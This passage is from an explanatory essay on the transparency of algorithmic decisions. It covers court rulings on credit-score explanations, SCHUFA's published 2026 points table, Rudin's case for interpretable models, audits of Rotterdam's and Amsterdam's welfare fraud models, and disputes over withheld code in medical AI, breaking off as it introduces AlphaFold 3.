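Some bureaus argued that they did not make decisions, because a bank or shop chose what to do with the score. The CJEU had largely ruled out this argument in December 2023, when it held in a case about SCHUFA that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, an article on the marketing news site PPC Land, reports that Austria's Federal Administrative Court applied this rule to a bureau that had denied making automated decisions.

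An explanation does not make an automated decision lawful. In September 2025 the Austrian authority found that a bureau had failed to explain a person's score and had also violated that person's right not to be subject to a fully automated decision. The privacy group noyb (2025) published the decision.

The most detailed German ruling came from the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden on 19 November 2025. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes a case that began in 2018, when someone applied for a €5,000 loan. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%. The bank classed this as "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan. The applicant had no negative payment history in SCHUFA's records. In 2020 Hesse's data protection commissioner accepted SCHUFA's standard information as sufficient.

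The Wiesbaden judges disagreed and ruled that SCHUFA must identify the data it used, rank them by their influence on the score, and explain why they help to predict whether someone will repay. It must also say whether the applicant's neighbourhood played a part and how changes in the data would have altered the result. The commissioner must take action against SCHUFA but can choose how.

SCHUFA may still keep its formula and statistical comparison groups secret, so the applicant will not be able to recalculate the 85.96%. The applicant should, however, receive a much better explanation than before, including counterfactuals. The judges allowed an appeal.

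Austria's Supreme Administrative Court limited what people can demand in two rulings on 11 June 2026. In one case, a man wanted the economic statistics that a bureau had used to calculate his score, arguing that they were his personal data. PPC Land reports that the court rejected this argument because general statistics do not describe any particular person, although the score does. But the judges left open whether a bureau must disclose such statistics as part of an explanation under Article 15(1)(h), the provision at issue in CK's case.

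The other ruling may affect more people. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019 and could have automatically refused him payment by invoice or instalments if the score was poor. The data protection authority ordered the bureau to explain the score, and the Federal Administrative Court upheld the order because the score could be decisive. The Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026) overturned that judgment because a possible effect was not enough, and the lower court had not established that the score had shaped an actual decision about him.

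CK meets this condition because the operator refused her a contract over her score. But someone who wants to understand their score before applying for a loan does not meet it, and a shopper may struggle to prove that a score was the reason a website never offered them payment by invoice.

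## The 2026 SCHUFA credit score: a model that can be added up by hand

The court's expert in Vienna wanted CK to be able to recalculate her own score. Germany's largest credit bureau, SCHUFA, has let people recalculate theirs since 17 March 2026. It holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country. Banks, phone companies and online shops consult it before they lend money, sign a contract or send goods on invoice.

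Before the change, SCHUFA calculated six different scores for six industries. Consumers saw a seventh, the "basic score", which did not match the scores companies used. Huertas writes in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that the old method drew on about 250 data points and the new one uses twelve criteria. BIIA, a trade association for the business information industry, describes the 250 as possible criteria from which SCHUFA picked twelve, so it is unclear how many any one old score used. Consumers and companies now see the same number, which SCHUFA calls "the world's first completely transparent score for creditworthiness checks".

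### Adding up a score

A consumer earns a published number of points for each of twelve criteria, and the score is the sum of these points. *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026), a guide from the consumer finance site Biallo, lists the range of points for each criterion, and SCHUFA's website gives most of the steps in between. The table omits some of these steps. Its last two columns apply the rules to an invented consumer. An "enquiry" is a company's request to SCHUFA for information about someone's creditworthiness.

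| Criterion | Published points | Invented consumer | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | None: 264. Just settled: 100. Settled one year ago: 135. Two years ago: 152 | None | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | Under 3 months: 0. From 3 months: 3. 1 year: 12. 4 years: 23. 10 years: 49. 20 years: 69. No contract: 18 | 10 years | 49 |
| Age of oldest credit card | Under 6 months: 0. After 6 months: 14. 1 year: 23. 5 years: 59. 10 years: 74. 15 years: 81. No card: 24 | 6 years | 59 |
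| Time at current address | Under 7 months: 0. From 7 months: 6. 10 years: 63. 15 years: 75. 20 years: 94 | 10½ years | 63 |
| Age of newest revolving credit line | Under 1 year: 0. Over 2 years, or none: 36 | None | 36 |
| Enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | None: 117. One: 82. Two: 44. Three or more: 0 | One | 82 |
| Enquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | None or one: 99. Two: 71. Three: 40. Four or more: 0 | Two | 71 |
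| New instalment loans, past 12 months | None: 66. Three or more: 0 | None | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of any instalment loan | No loan, or up to 3 years: 61. Over 6 years: 0 | No loan | 61 |
| Credit status | Instalment loan open or badly settled: 0. Never had one: 9. Repaid: 19 | Never had one | 9 |
| Property loan or guarantee for one | No: 0. Yes: 55 | No | 0 |
| Identity check on record | No: 0. Yes: 38 | Yes | 38 |
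| **Total** | **100 to 999** | | **798** |

According to Expatica, a website for people living abroad, a score of 776 or more is "outstanding", 709 to 775 is "good", 642 to 708 is "acceptable" and anything lower is "sufficient". The consumer is well within the top band.

Now suppose she overlooked a bill. A company can report a default to SCHUFA if, among other conditions, the customer has not disputed the debt and has ignored at least two written reminders. While the bill remains unpaid, SCHUFA calculates no score for her and tells companies only that a default exists. Once she pays, she gets 100 points for the first criterion instead of 264, so her total falls to 798 − 164 = 634, which is in the lowest band. If nothing else changed, she would have 669 points a year later and 686 after two years. SCHUFA deletes a settled default after three years, which would bring her back to 798.

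She can work out other changes just as easily. Moving to a new flat would lower her score by 63 points to 735, in the "good" band. Getting a first credit card also lowers the score, which is less obvious. SCHUFA gives 24 points to people with no credit card and none to those who have had their first card for less than six months. Applying for the card also counts as an enquiry, which takes off another 35 points if it is the only one that year. Even after a year, a first card adds only 23 points, one fewer than having no card.

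The score is simulatable by Lipton's standards, since anyone who can add twelve numbers can work through the whole model. It is also decomposable, because each input has an ordinary meaning and its own fixed value. The one small gap is that SCHUFA's description of the payment criterion gives no point value for an enquiry from a debt collector, which SCHUFA warns also lowers the score for twelve months.

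### Where the points come from

As far as outsiders can tell, the score does not meet Lipton's third standard, algorithmic transparency. SCHUFA explains the criteria by referring to statistics on who defaults, but its explanations include neither those statistics nor the procedure that turned them into points. A reader can see that ten years at an address is worth 63 points but cannot tell whether the data support 63, 40 or 90.

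Statisticians often build scorecards like this one with logistic regression. They use records of which past customers defaulted to fit a formula in which the logarithm of the odds of repayment is a sum of one term for each fact about the customer. They then rescale the terms and round them to whole points. On such a scorecard, a fixed number of points always multiplies the odds by the same factor, so a reader needs to know the scale to turn points into risk. If 50 points doubled the odds, the invented consumer's loss of 164 points would divide her odds of repaying by about ten; if doubling took 100 points, it would divide them by about three. The points table would be the same in both cases. SCHUFA may have used another method, but readers would still be unable to work out a probability from the points alone.

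The score also doesn't determine the outcome of an application. Each lender chooses its own cut-off, and Jäger notes that banks may consider income and spending too. Someone with 735 points can calculate what would take her to 776, but she may not know whether the higher score would change her bank's decision.

Her bank may not use the new score yet. In the spring of 2026, only about 25% of the companies that had bought the old industry scores were using it, including eight of SCHUFA's 100 largest score customers. SCHUFA expected about 50% of customers, and 25 of the largest 100, to have switched by the end of the year. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval before they can switch, so the transition runs until the end of 2028. Until then, the claim that consumers and companies see the same score holds only for companies that have switched. Christine Steffen of the consumer advice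 centre in North Rhine-Westphalia told Jäger that people cannot be sure which score a company is applying to them, or how it was calculated.

### Complaints about a score that people could see

Publishing the points table does not seem to have ended complaints about secrecy. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report from Germany's federation of consumer organisations, analyses cases that people brought to local advice centres from March to May 2026. Several people had dropped from "outstanding" to a lower band although neither their finances nor their payment habits had changed. Some asked SCHUFA why and received only general information about the method. One man wrote in early April and had received no reply by May.

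The advice centres passed on cases that they found especially striking, so vzbv warns against inferring from them how common such problems are, either among people seeking advice or in the population. SCHUFA's own figures, reported by Huertas, give a rough idea of the scale of one problem, a drop to a lower band. Under the new score, 83% of consumers stay in the same band, 9% move up and 8% move down, most often from "outstanding" to "good". If those shares applied to all 68 million people on file, more than five million would have moved down.

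People who dropped to a lower band when SCHUFA replaced its old model cannot work out why from the new table. A full answer would have to compare the two models, and only the new one is public. The scores are also on different scales, so an old score of 98.5% does not correspond to 985 points. People can see which criteria they now do badly on, but they can't find out which of these counted less against them in the old model.

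Other people understood how they had lost points but objected to the rule. "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" asked one. A man with more than €300,000 in ready money and no debts complained about his score of 695. The table partly explains his score, because none of the twelve criteria covers savings or income, and someone who has never borrowed misses out on the 55 points for a property loan and 10 of the 19 for credit status. This explanation would probably not satisfy him, because he was complaining that the score misjudged him, and seeing how the points add up does not settle whether it did.

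A 22-year-old said that the score treated circumstances normal for his age as risks. According to Jäger, SCHUFA does not use age as a criterion. But 244 of the 999 points depend on how long someone has had a bank contract, a credit card and an address, and no 22-year-old has had a credit card for fifteen years. Age therefore affects the score indirectly, and readers can see this only because SCHUFA has published the points.

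### SCHUFA's reasons

SCHUFA answers most of these objections with statistics. It says people who have lived at an address for only a short time are more likely to get into payment difficulties, and it gives similar reasons for counting enquiries. It awards points for a property loan because people with such loans default less often and a bank will already have checked their finances in detail. On young people, it replies that two thirds of 18- to 25-year-olds have a "good" or "outstanding" score, and that scores can now improve quickly.

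SCHUFA has also relaxed its rules on comparing offers. It counts several enquiries within 28 days as one, so a person can ask a few banks about current accounts without losing points for each enquiry. SCHUFA puts the weight of enquiries at about 20%, down from 40% in the old bank score. The new figure roughly matches the table, where the two enquiry criteria are worth up to 216 of the 999 points, or 22%, but outsiders cannot check the old figure in this way.

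These replies explain why SCHUFA chose the criteria, but they do not justify the number of points. People who have just moved may default more often, but the replies do not establish how much more often, or whether the difference persists among people who match on the other eleven criteria. The other criteria matter because the meaning of a weight depends on which other inputs the model has, as Lipton's example of vaccination and flu risk shows. A person who moves after twenty years in one home loses 94 points. Someone who takes out three instalment loans in a year loses 66 under the criterion for new loans, though they may lose further points under others. A critic who finds this difference odd would need the data to show that the point values are wrong.

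Even if good data showed that recent movers default more often, by exactly as much as the points imply, most of them would still pay their bills, and many would have moved for a job or to look after a relative. People could still disagree about whether it is fair for a lender to judge them by the group's average, and default rates can't settle that. The person who asked about their flat may have been asking about this fairness, in which case a fuller account of the calculation would not have helped.

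Section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, a new provision on credit scoring, took effect in November 2026. vzbv calls it the first comprehensive statutory basis for scoring, with more specific requirements on transparency and the data that bureaus may use. People still have to enforce their individual rights under the GDPR. vzbv welcomed the law in June but doubted that it had settled the matter. It wanted lawmakers to answer several questions, including how consumers could learn how a score affects their chances of getting a loan, how to stop criteria unrelated to payment from unfairly disadvantaging people, and how to ensure the quality and validity of the data and models.

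### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Despite these gaps, the people in vzbv's report could argue about specific rules, which CK could not. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that important decisions about people should always rest on models of this kind. Such models are inherently interpretable, meaning that people can follow the model's own calculation and need no separate explanation. Rudin uses "black box" in both its senses, secret and incomprehensible.

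Her main objection to explaining a black box is that the explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it always matched the model, one could use it instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person affected can't tell whether theirs is that case.

Rudin's leading example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its owner keeps the formula secret. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica fitted a simpler formula to COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and found that race made a difference even after they accounted for age and criminal record. Rudin replied that their formula could have misrepresented how COMPAS uses age, which might have produced the apparent effect of race. Her point was that outsiders were arguing about a substitute formula because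 they couldn't see the original, and she did not claim that COMPAS was fair.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to correct. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York with an excellent record of rehabilitation, was up for parole when he found a mistake in his COMPAS questionnaire. He could not show how much it had affected his score, because the weights were secret. Someone whose SCHUFA file has the wrong moving date can calculate exactly how many points the error added or subtracted. Getting the date corrected may still be a nuisance. SCHUFA asked one of vzbv's complainants for a registration certificate that he would have to pay for.

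As an alternative to COMPAS, Rudin presents a rule list that a program called CORELS had learned from the Florida data:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

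The whole model fits on a postcard. A 30-year-old with two prior offences reaches the fourth rule, which predicts no arrest. Because people can read the rules, they can see that the first one treats young men differently from young women, which many would find objectionable.

Rudin reports that this list is about as accurate as COMPAS. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found a similar result in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), using the records of about 7,000 defendants. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, and a simple formula using only age and number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time. Predicting "no arrest" for everyone would have been right about 55% of the time, since roughly 45% of these defendants were arrested again within two years.

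So the simple models were no less accurate here, though partly because no method predicted arrests very well. It is also unclear how complicated COMPAS is. Dressel and Farid wrote that it might use up to 137 pieces of information about a person, and the company replied that the risk score used only six. If so, the secret model may be nearly as short as the simple ones, and publishing it might be enough to make it readable.

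### Does simplicity cost accuracy?

A less accurate credit score harms people, because the lender refuses more who would have repaid and lends to more who will struggle. The usual objection to Rudin is that simple models can cause this harm by missing patterns that complex ones find. Rudin calls this trade-off between simplicity and accuracy a myth for data with meaningful columns, such as age, debts and past payments. When such data are noisy, many different models predict about equally well, and she expects at least one of them will usually be simple. She also argues that people who can read a model notice faults in its data and can fix them.

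Evidence from credit scoring is mixed on whether interpretable models are as accurate as complex ones. In 2018 the American scoring company FICO ran a competition to explain black-box predictions about home loans. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead, and found it about as accurate as the best black boxes they tried. But in *Benchmarking State-of-the-Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring* (2015), Stefan Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on eight sets of credit data. Several complex methods beat logistic regression, the industry's standard.

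More recent work gives Rudin qualified support. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), by Sven Kruschel and colleagues, compared seven types of additive model with seven common machine learning methods on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Additive models, like SCHUFA's score, compute a separate contribution from each input and sum them. But the models in the study could draw a detailed curve for each input, whereas SCHUFA allows only a few steps. Complex methods are also improving. *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2025), by Noah Hollmann and colleagues, reported that a large neural network, trained beforehand on artificial tables, outperformed the previous best methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. It is too early to say what this means for scores like SCHUFA's, because those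 previous methods were themselves mostly hard to interpret and a credit bureau has far more than 10,000 rows.

None of these studies tested the SCHUFA score itself. A standard test would measure how often a randomly chosen person who later defaulted had a lower score than a randomly chosen person who did not. For a useless score, this would happen half the time. Huertas reports SCHUFA's assurance that the new score predicts defaults well and that business customers have confirmed this in their own tests, but gives no figure that would allow a comparison with the old scores. The old and new methods mostly agree, since 83% of people stayed in the same band, but they could be making the same mistakes.

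Huertas warns lenders that twelve criteria may distinguish less finely between borrowers than the old method did, and suggests they consider whether they need other data or their own models. A bank that follows this advice could feed the SCHUFA score into a larger, undisclosed model. Its customers could then check their 798 points by hand but still not know why the bank had rejected them.

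## Rotterdam's welfare fraud model: full access to a model too large to read

SCHUFA's credit score has twelve inputs, and anyone can look up how many points each is worth. Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a machine learning model that had 315 inputs. Officials ranked recipients by their predicted risk of breaking the benefit rules, and each year they investigated about 1,000 people from the top of the list. Some only had to provide bank statements or proof of address. Investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. People could lose their benefits over small errors.

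The newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained this model and published their findings in March 2023. They could look up every number in it and run it on fictional people, but they could not read it the way a consumer reads SCHUFA's table.

### How the reporters got the model

Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities the reporters contacted, only Rotterdam shared its code. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes a process that took nearly two years. Rotterdam first released the model's training code, the list of inputs, its own evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. After months of negotiation, it also released the model file, in the version it had used in 2020 and 2021. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine*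 (2023), a republication of WIRED's story, the city released the file after facing possible court action.

The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of how each input was distributed. But the reporters found the data behind the charts, 12,707 real records, in the source code of the web page containing them. The records had no names or postcodes. The city said that "this should not have happened" and asked the reporters to delete the data. The reporters kept it for their analysis and decided to delete it after publication. The data lacked an important column, the labels, which record whether investigators had found that each person broke the rules.

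### Adding up 500 trees

Rotterdam's model is a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the results of many decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. The training code builds the trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones.

An invented example with two trees shows how the model computes a score. The first tree gives −0.2 to a person without children, +0.6 to a parent with more than 60 days of financial problems, and 0 to any other parent. The second tree uses only the length of the financial problems, and gives +0.2 for more than 60 days and −0.2 otherwise. The model adds the two numbers and converts the sum, s, to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

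| Person | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No children, no financial problems | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| No children, financial problems | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Children, no financial problems | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| Children and financial problems | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 | 0.69 |

Having children adds 0.2 to the sum for someone without financial problems and 0.8 for someone with them. A table like SCHUFA's, with a fixed number of points for each fact, could not represent this model.

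Rotterdam's model has 500 trees with up to nine questions each. *rotterdam risk scores*, a page by the maker of a public interface to the model, shows one of them. A person who had a child before the age of 17.5, has lived at the same address for less than 4,550 days and meets a few other conditions gets 0.0066 from this tree. Anyone can follow this tree and, with enough patience, the other 499. At ten seconds per question, working out one person's score would take at most twelve and a half hours. Changing a single fact about that person could then change the path through many of the trees.

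The interface can also print the conditions that a person meets across all the trees. One example lists over a hundred, including an age between 47.5 and 64.5 and more than 170.5 words written by a social worker, and ends with a score of 0.6661. Each condition is clear, but the list doesn't show which ones mattered.

Some inputs are hard to interpret even on their own. Of the 315 inputs, 54 are caseworkers' subjective judgements. In the field for general observations, the city converted any comment to 1 and a blank to 0, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results". Another input was a code for the person's language. About half the people in the data had the code 0, and the city did not know what that code meant.

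### Experiments on real and invented people

Braun and colleagues therefore studied the model mainly by running it. They first compared the scores of real groups in the training data, such as parents and people without children. Because these groups also differ in other ways, the researchers then made copies of the data in which they gave everyone the same value for one characteristic. For example, everyone was a man in one copy and a woman in another. They counted a score as high-risk if it exceeded the cut-off for the top 10% of scores in the original training data.

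The two methods could give different results. Parents were about 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the whole dataset. When the reporters gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the figure was only 1.09, so most of the difference came from other characteristics that parents tend to have. Women's scores were on average 0.01 higher than men's, but the gap grew to almost 0.02 when only gender changed.

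Age had the strongest effect of any single input. Changing it moved the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, and younger people scored higher. When all the inputs about language were set to poor Dutch for everyone, people were about 2.2 times as likely to be in the high-risk group as when those inputs were set to good Dutch.

WIRED also started with a typical 30-year-old man on welfare and changed him step by step into "Sara", an invented single mother. People above position 27,000 on the list were at risk of investigation.

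| Change | Places moved | New position |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16,815 |
| Female | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggling to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

A second invented person, "Yusef", reached a similar position. He speaks Arabic but not Dutch, shares a flat in a neighbourhood with many migrants, and has a caseworker who doubts he will find work. When the reporters combined features of both profiles, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

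The positions are estimates. The reporters did not have the city's list, so they generated 30,000 scores from the average and spread that Rotterdam gave them. The number of places each change moves someone also depends on the order in which the changes are made, because the effect of one characteristic depends on the others.

### Poor predictions from poor data

Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. Investigators found breaches among about 21% of randomly selected people. If the 50% refers to the same measure, about 32 of every 100 people the model flagged would have broken the rules, and the city would have investigated the other 68 without finding a breach. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed a different measure for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing". That seems a little harsh if the city's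 figure is right, but even then the model is a weak basis for searching someone's home.

The training data help to explain the poor performance. About half of the people in the data had broken the rules, far more than in the random sample, because the city had investigated many of them after anonymous tips or in checks on particular groups. If the city had investigated most men at random and most women after tips, the model could have learned to associate women with fraud even if women broke the rules no more often than men. The reporters could not tell whether this had happened, because the city would not say how it had selected each person.

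Young people were also underrepresented, even though age was the model's most important input. The sample included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have included about 880.

The labels also failed to distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate fraud. Someone with poor Dutch may well be more likely to fill in a form wrongly. Julia Dressel, co-author of the COMPAS study described earlier, told WIRED that the model turned such mistakes into an association between poor Dutch and fraud.

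Rotterdam accepted the main findings and said it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests. It had changed the selection of inputs four times before it stopped using the model in 2021, and now considered the language inputs an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. It defended the purpose of the checks, arguing that people face worse consequences the longer an unreported change goes unnoticed. Annemarie de Rotte, the city's director of income, said Rotterdam had shared the model partly to learn from others. The city declined to share details of the replacement it was developing.

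### The limits of testing

Experiments like these show how a model treats the cases auditors try. They can reveal disparities between groups, and access to the data can reveal gaps such as the missing young people. But auditors cannot try every combination of inputs. Even if all 315 inputs were yes-or-no questions, the number of combinations would have 95 digits. Some combinations would describe people who are very unlikely to exist, such as a pensioner with a newborn, so the model's scores for them would matter little.

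Having the model file helps somewhat. For example, an auditor can tell that an input found in none of the trees never affects anyone's score. For inputs that appear in many trees, the auditor can measure an effect with the experiments but can't learn from them why the training code produced that combination of questions.

Without the labels, the reporters also could not tell whether the disparities reflected real differences in behaviour. Parents might have broken the rules more often than other people, or the model might have been wrong about them more often.

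### Explaining one person's score

An advisory committee convened by the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit considered what the city could tell a flagged resident about her own case. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (2023), El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues give a sample explanation, in which a certain number of trees selected someone because of their age and another number because of their living situation. They judged this explanation too complex to be meaningful and practically impossible to contest. It is also a simplification, because each tree adds a number to a sum rather than selecting anyone. The committee recommended simpler methods, which would let a city say that it selected someone because their age was in a certain range and they had a certain living situation.

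Feature attribution methods try to explain a complex model's output by dividing it among the inputs. A popular one is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. In its simplest form, SHAP replaces the inputs of a reference case with a person's inputs one at a time, measures how much the output changes at each step, and averages each input's effect over every possible order.

For example, the parent with financial problems from the two invented trees has a sum of 0.8. The reference case, someone with neither children nor financial problems, has a sum of −0.4.

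| Order of changes | Effect of children | Effect of financial problems |
|---|---|---|
| Children first | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| Financial problems first | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Average | +0.5 | +0.7 |

The averages add up to 1.2, exactly the difference between the two people. The parent can see from them that her financial problems contributed more than her children did. If the city had recorded those problems wrongly, she would know that the error was worth correcting.

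But the trees contain neither +0.5 nor +0.7. A different model could start at −0.4, add 0.5 for children and add 0.7 for financial problems. It would give this parent the same sum and the same attributions, but it would give someone with financial problems and no children 0.3, while the trees give 0. The attributions also depend on the reference case. If the reference case is a parent without financial problems, her children contribute nothing and her financial problems contribute 1.0. An attribution can therefore be correct for a particular comparison without describing how the model calculates.

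### Amsterdam's more readable model

Amsterdam built Smart Check, a model for deciding which new welfare applications to investigate, to try to avoid Rotterdam's problems. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from *MIT Technology Review*, the city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Its 15 inputs did not include gender, nationality or age.

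Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that also adds up many small trees, but normally uses only one input in each tree. All the trees for an input combine into a single curve, so a person can read off how much any value of that input contributes. Developers can add terms for pairs of inputs, but the model is still far easier to read than 500 trees that mix hundreds of inputs.

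The city gave reporters the code and several versions of the model. It could not legally share individual applicants' records, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and gave them the totals. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, this required trust because the city could have supplied false numbers, but the reporters saw no sign that it had.

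Hauer, Krafft and Zweig, in *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms to achieve accountability of artificial intelligence*, argue that neither the training code nor the trained model is enough by itself to understand how a system behaves. The two Dutch cases show what further kinds of access can add:

| Access | What an auditor can do with it | Rotterdam | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|
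| Documents and training code | Examine the design | Yes | Yes |
| Running the model (black-box access) | Compare scores for chosen cases | Yes | Yes |
| The model file (white-box access) | Look up every step of the calculation | Yes | Yes |
| Individual training records | Find gaps in the data | By accident, without labels | No |
| Outcomes of investigations | Compare error rates between groups | No | Totals only |

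With the outcomes, the reporters could check whether Smart Check made more mistakes about some groups than others, which they could not do in Rotterdam. The answer depended on the measure. The first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants, which suggests bias against the non-Dutch. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 33.3% of the non-Dutch and 39.6% of the Dutch, which suggests bias against the Dutch.

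The city chose to equalise the first measure. It retrained the model after giving some past cases more weight and others less, and most of the difference disappeared. It then tried the new version on almost 1,600 real applications in 2023. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted to reduce them. The city ended the project that November.

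Lighthouse Reports could explain the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers under the old process had flagged only about 7% of people, so the city had probably set the cut-off too low. The reversal of the bias was harder to explain, even though the model was readable. Its curves show how it scores an application, but the error rates also depend on who applies and what investigators find.

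Amsterdam described Smart Check in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Algorithm Register, an official Dutch database. The city had claimed there that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and assessed applications better than staff. The trial undermined both claims. They were still in the entry when the city last updated it in September 2025, although it also listed the model as out of use.

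### Kroll's case against inscrutability

The computer scientist Kroll (2018) argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that no computer system is wholly inscrutable. People can understand a system through its design, including its goals and the reasons for building it that way, and through its inputs, outputs and effects. Whoever deploys a system has decided that it is fit for some purpose, and others can demand the reasons for that decision. Kroll attributes opacity mainly to the power of the people who control the system. He calls it malpractice to apply machine learning to data without considering what the results should capture.

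Much of what happened in Rotterdam supports him. The most damaging discoveries concerned the design and the data, such as the 52 young people and the single label for mistakes and fraud, and none of them required reading the model's 500 trees. The training code included a test for whether the model flagged some groups too often. The city never ran that test, although De Rotte said the city ran similar ones.

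But Rotterdam also lacked some of the understanding that Kroll expects of a system's operators. It used a language code without knowing what the code meant, and in 2021 the city politician Richard Moti insisted that there was "no bias in both the input and output". Kroll could reasonably call this malpractice, but his argument would then show only that Rotterdam could have built a model it understood, not that anyone understood the model it had.

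Kroll accepts that audits may not fully uncover how a system works, but he thinks people often don't need to know. This seems right for deciding whether Rotterdam should have used the model, since its weak predictions and poor data were reason enough to stop, but it is less satisfactory for someone the model flagged. Kroll rejects an individual right to explanation as a remedy for opacity, partly because explaining single decisions does not reveal unfairness between groups. The CJEU later based such a right on people's need to contest decisions about themselves. A Rotterdam resident could have used the reporters' findings to argue that the city should not rely on the model, but she could not have learned from them how her own 315 entries produced her score.

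## AlphaFold 3: rebuilding a model whose code was withheld

The reporters who studied Rotterdam's welfare model could run it because the city eventually gave them the file, but scientists who read about a new model in a journal often have only the paper. If the developers withhold the code and weights, readers must either trust the results or rebuild the model from its description. Several teams have rebuilt AlphaFold 3 this way. It is a Google DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of biological molecules.

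### An earlier dispute over breast cancer screening

In January 2020 a team at Google Health reported in *Nature* that its model could detect breast cancer in mammograms and outperformed radiologists in some settings. The team did not release its code, which it said had "a large number of dependencies on internal tooling, infrastructure and hardware". It maintained that its description of the methods was detailed enough for others to replicate the work with publicly available software.

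Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) disagreed in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*. They checked whether the paper on Google's model gave the basic training settings for each of the model's three networks, such as the learning rate, which controls how far training shifts the weights at each step. Of the 16 settings that applied, eight were missing and one was unclear. The paper also lacked the settings for augmentation, which randomly alters the training images to make them more varied.

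The critics argued that a written description can hide the complexity of a deep learning model, and that small details of the code can markedly affect the results, so even a complete list of settings would not have satisfied them. For example, "we rotated the images at random" doesn't say how far to rotate them or whether to crop them first, both of which working code has to specify.

The critics accepted that privacy rules restrict the sharing of patient records, but they did not think this excused Google from releasing its code. If Google could not share the records, it could publish the model's predictions alongside the correct answers, or let a few independent researchers check the analysis.

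Google's researchers, McKinney, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, replied in the same issue. They wrote that any researcher could apply for their British data, but that the American data belonged to a hospital system and were not theirs to share. They supplied the missing settings in an addendum but withheld the code, saying that most of their work built on open-source software and much of the rest only moved data around Google's computers. They also withheld the weights, arguing that attackers might extract information about the training data from them and that people might misuse an unapproved medical device. They added that medical technology had to remain commercially sustainable.

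Privacy is a good reason to withhold the American records and a plausible reason to withhold the weights, but it has little bearing on the code. The addendum also undermines the team's claim that its original description was sufficient, because that description lacked half the settings on the critics' list.

The dispute does not seem to have changed medical publishing much. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) found that about 13% of papers in the field released their code. *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (2026) found links to code in fewer than 20% of papers from PubMed, a database of medical research. The two samples differ, so even this small increase may not be real.

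*Beyond Size and Growth* (2025), a paper on lung cancer screening, cites the standards of Haibe-Kains and colleagues but withholds its model's code because of "dependencies on internal tooling and infrastructure" and the developers' patent applications. The developers released the model's predictions and the code that evaluates them, so outsiders can check the scores.

### What AlphaFold 3 predicts

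A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in that shape. A user of AlphaFold 3 enters a protein's sequence along with any molecules that might attach to it, such as DNA, another protein or a drug. The model predicts the position of every atom and estimates how far off each position may be. It starts with random positions and adjusts them step by step until they form a plausible structure.

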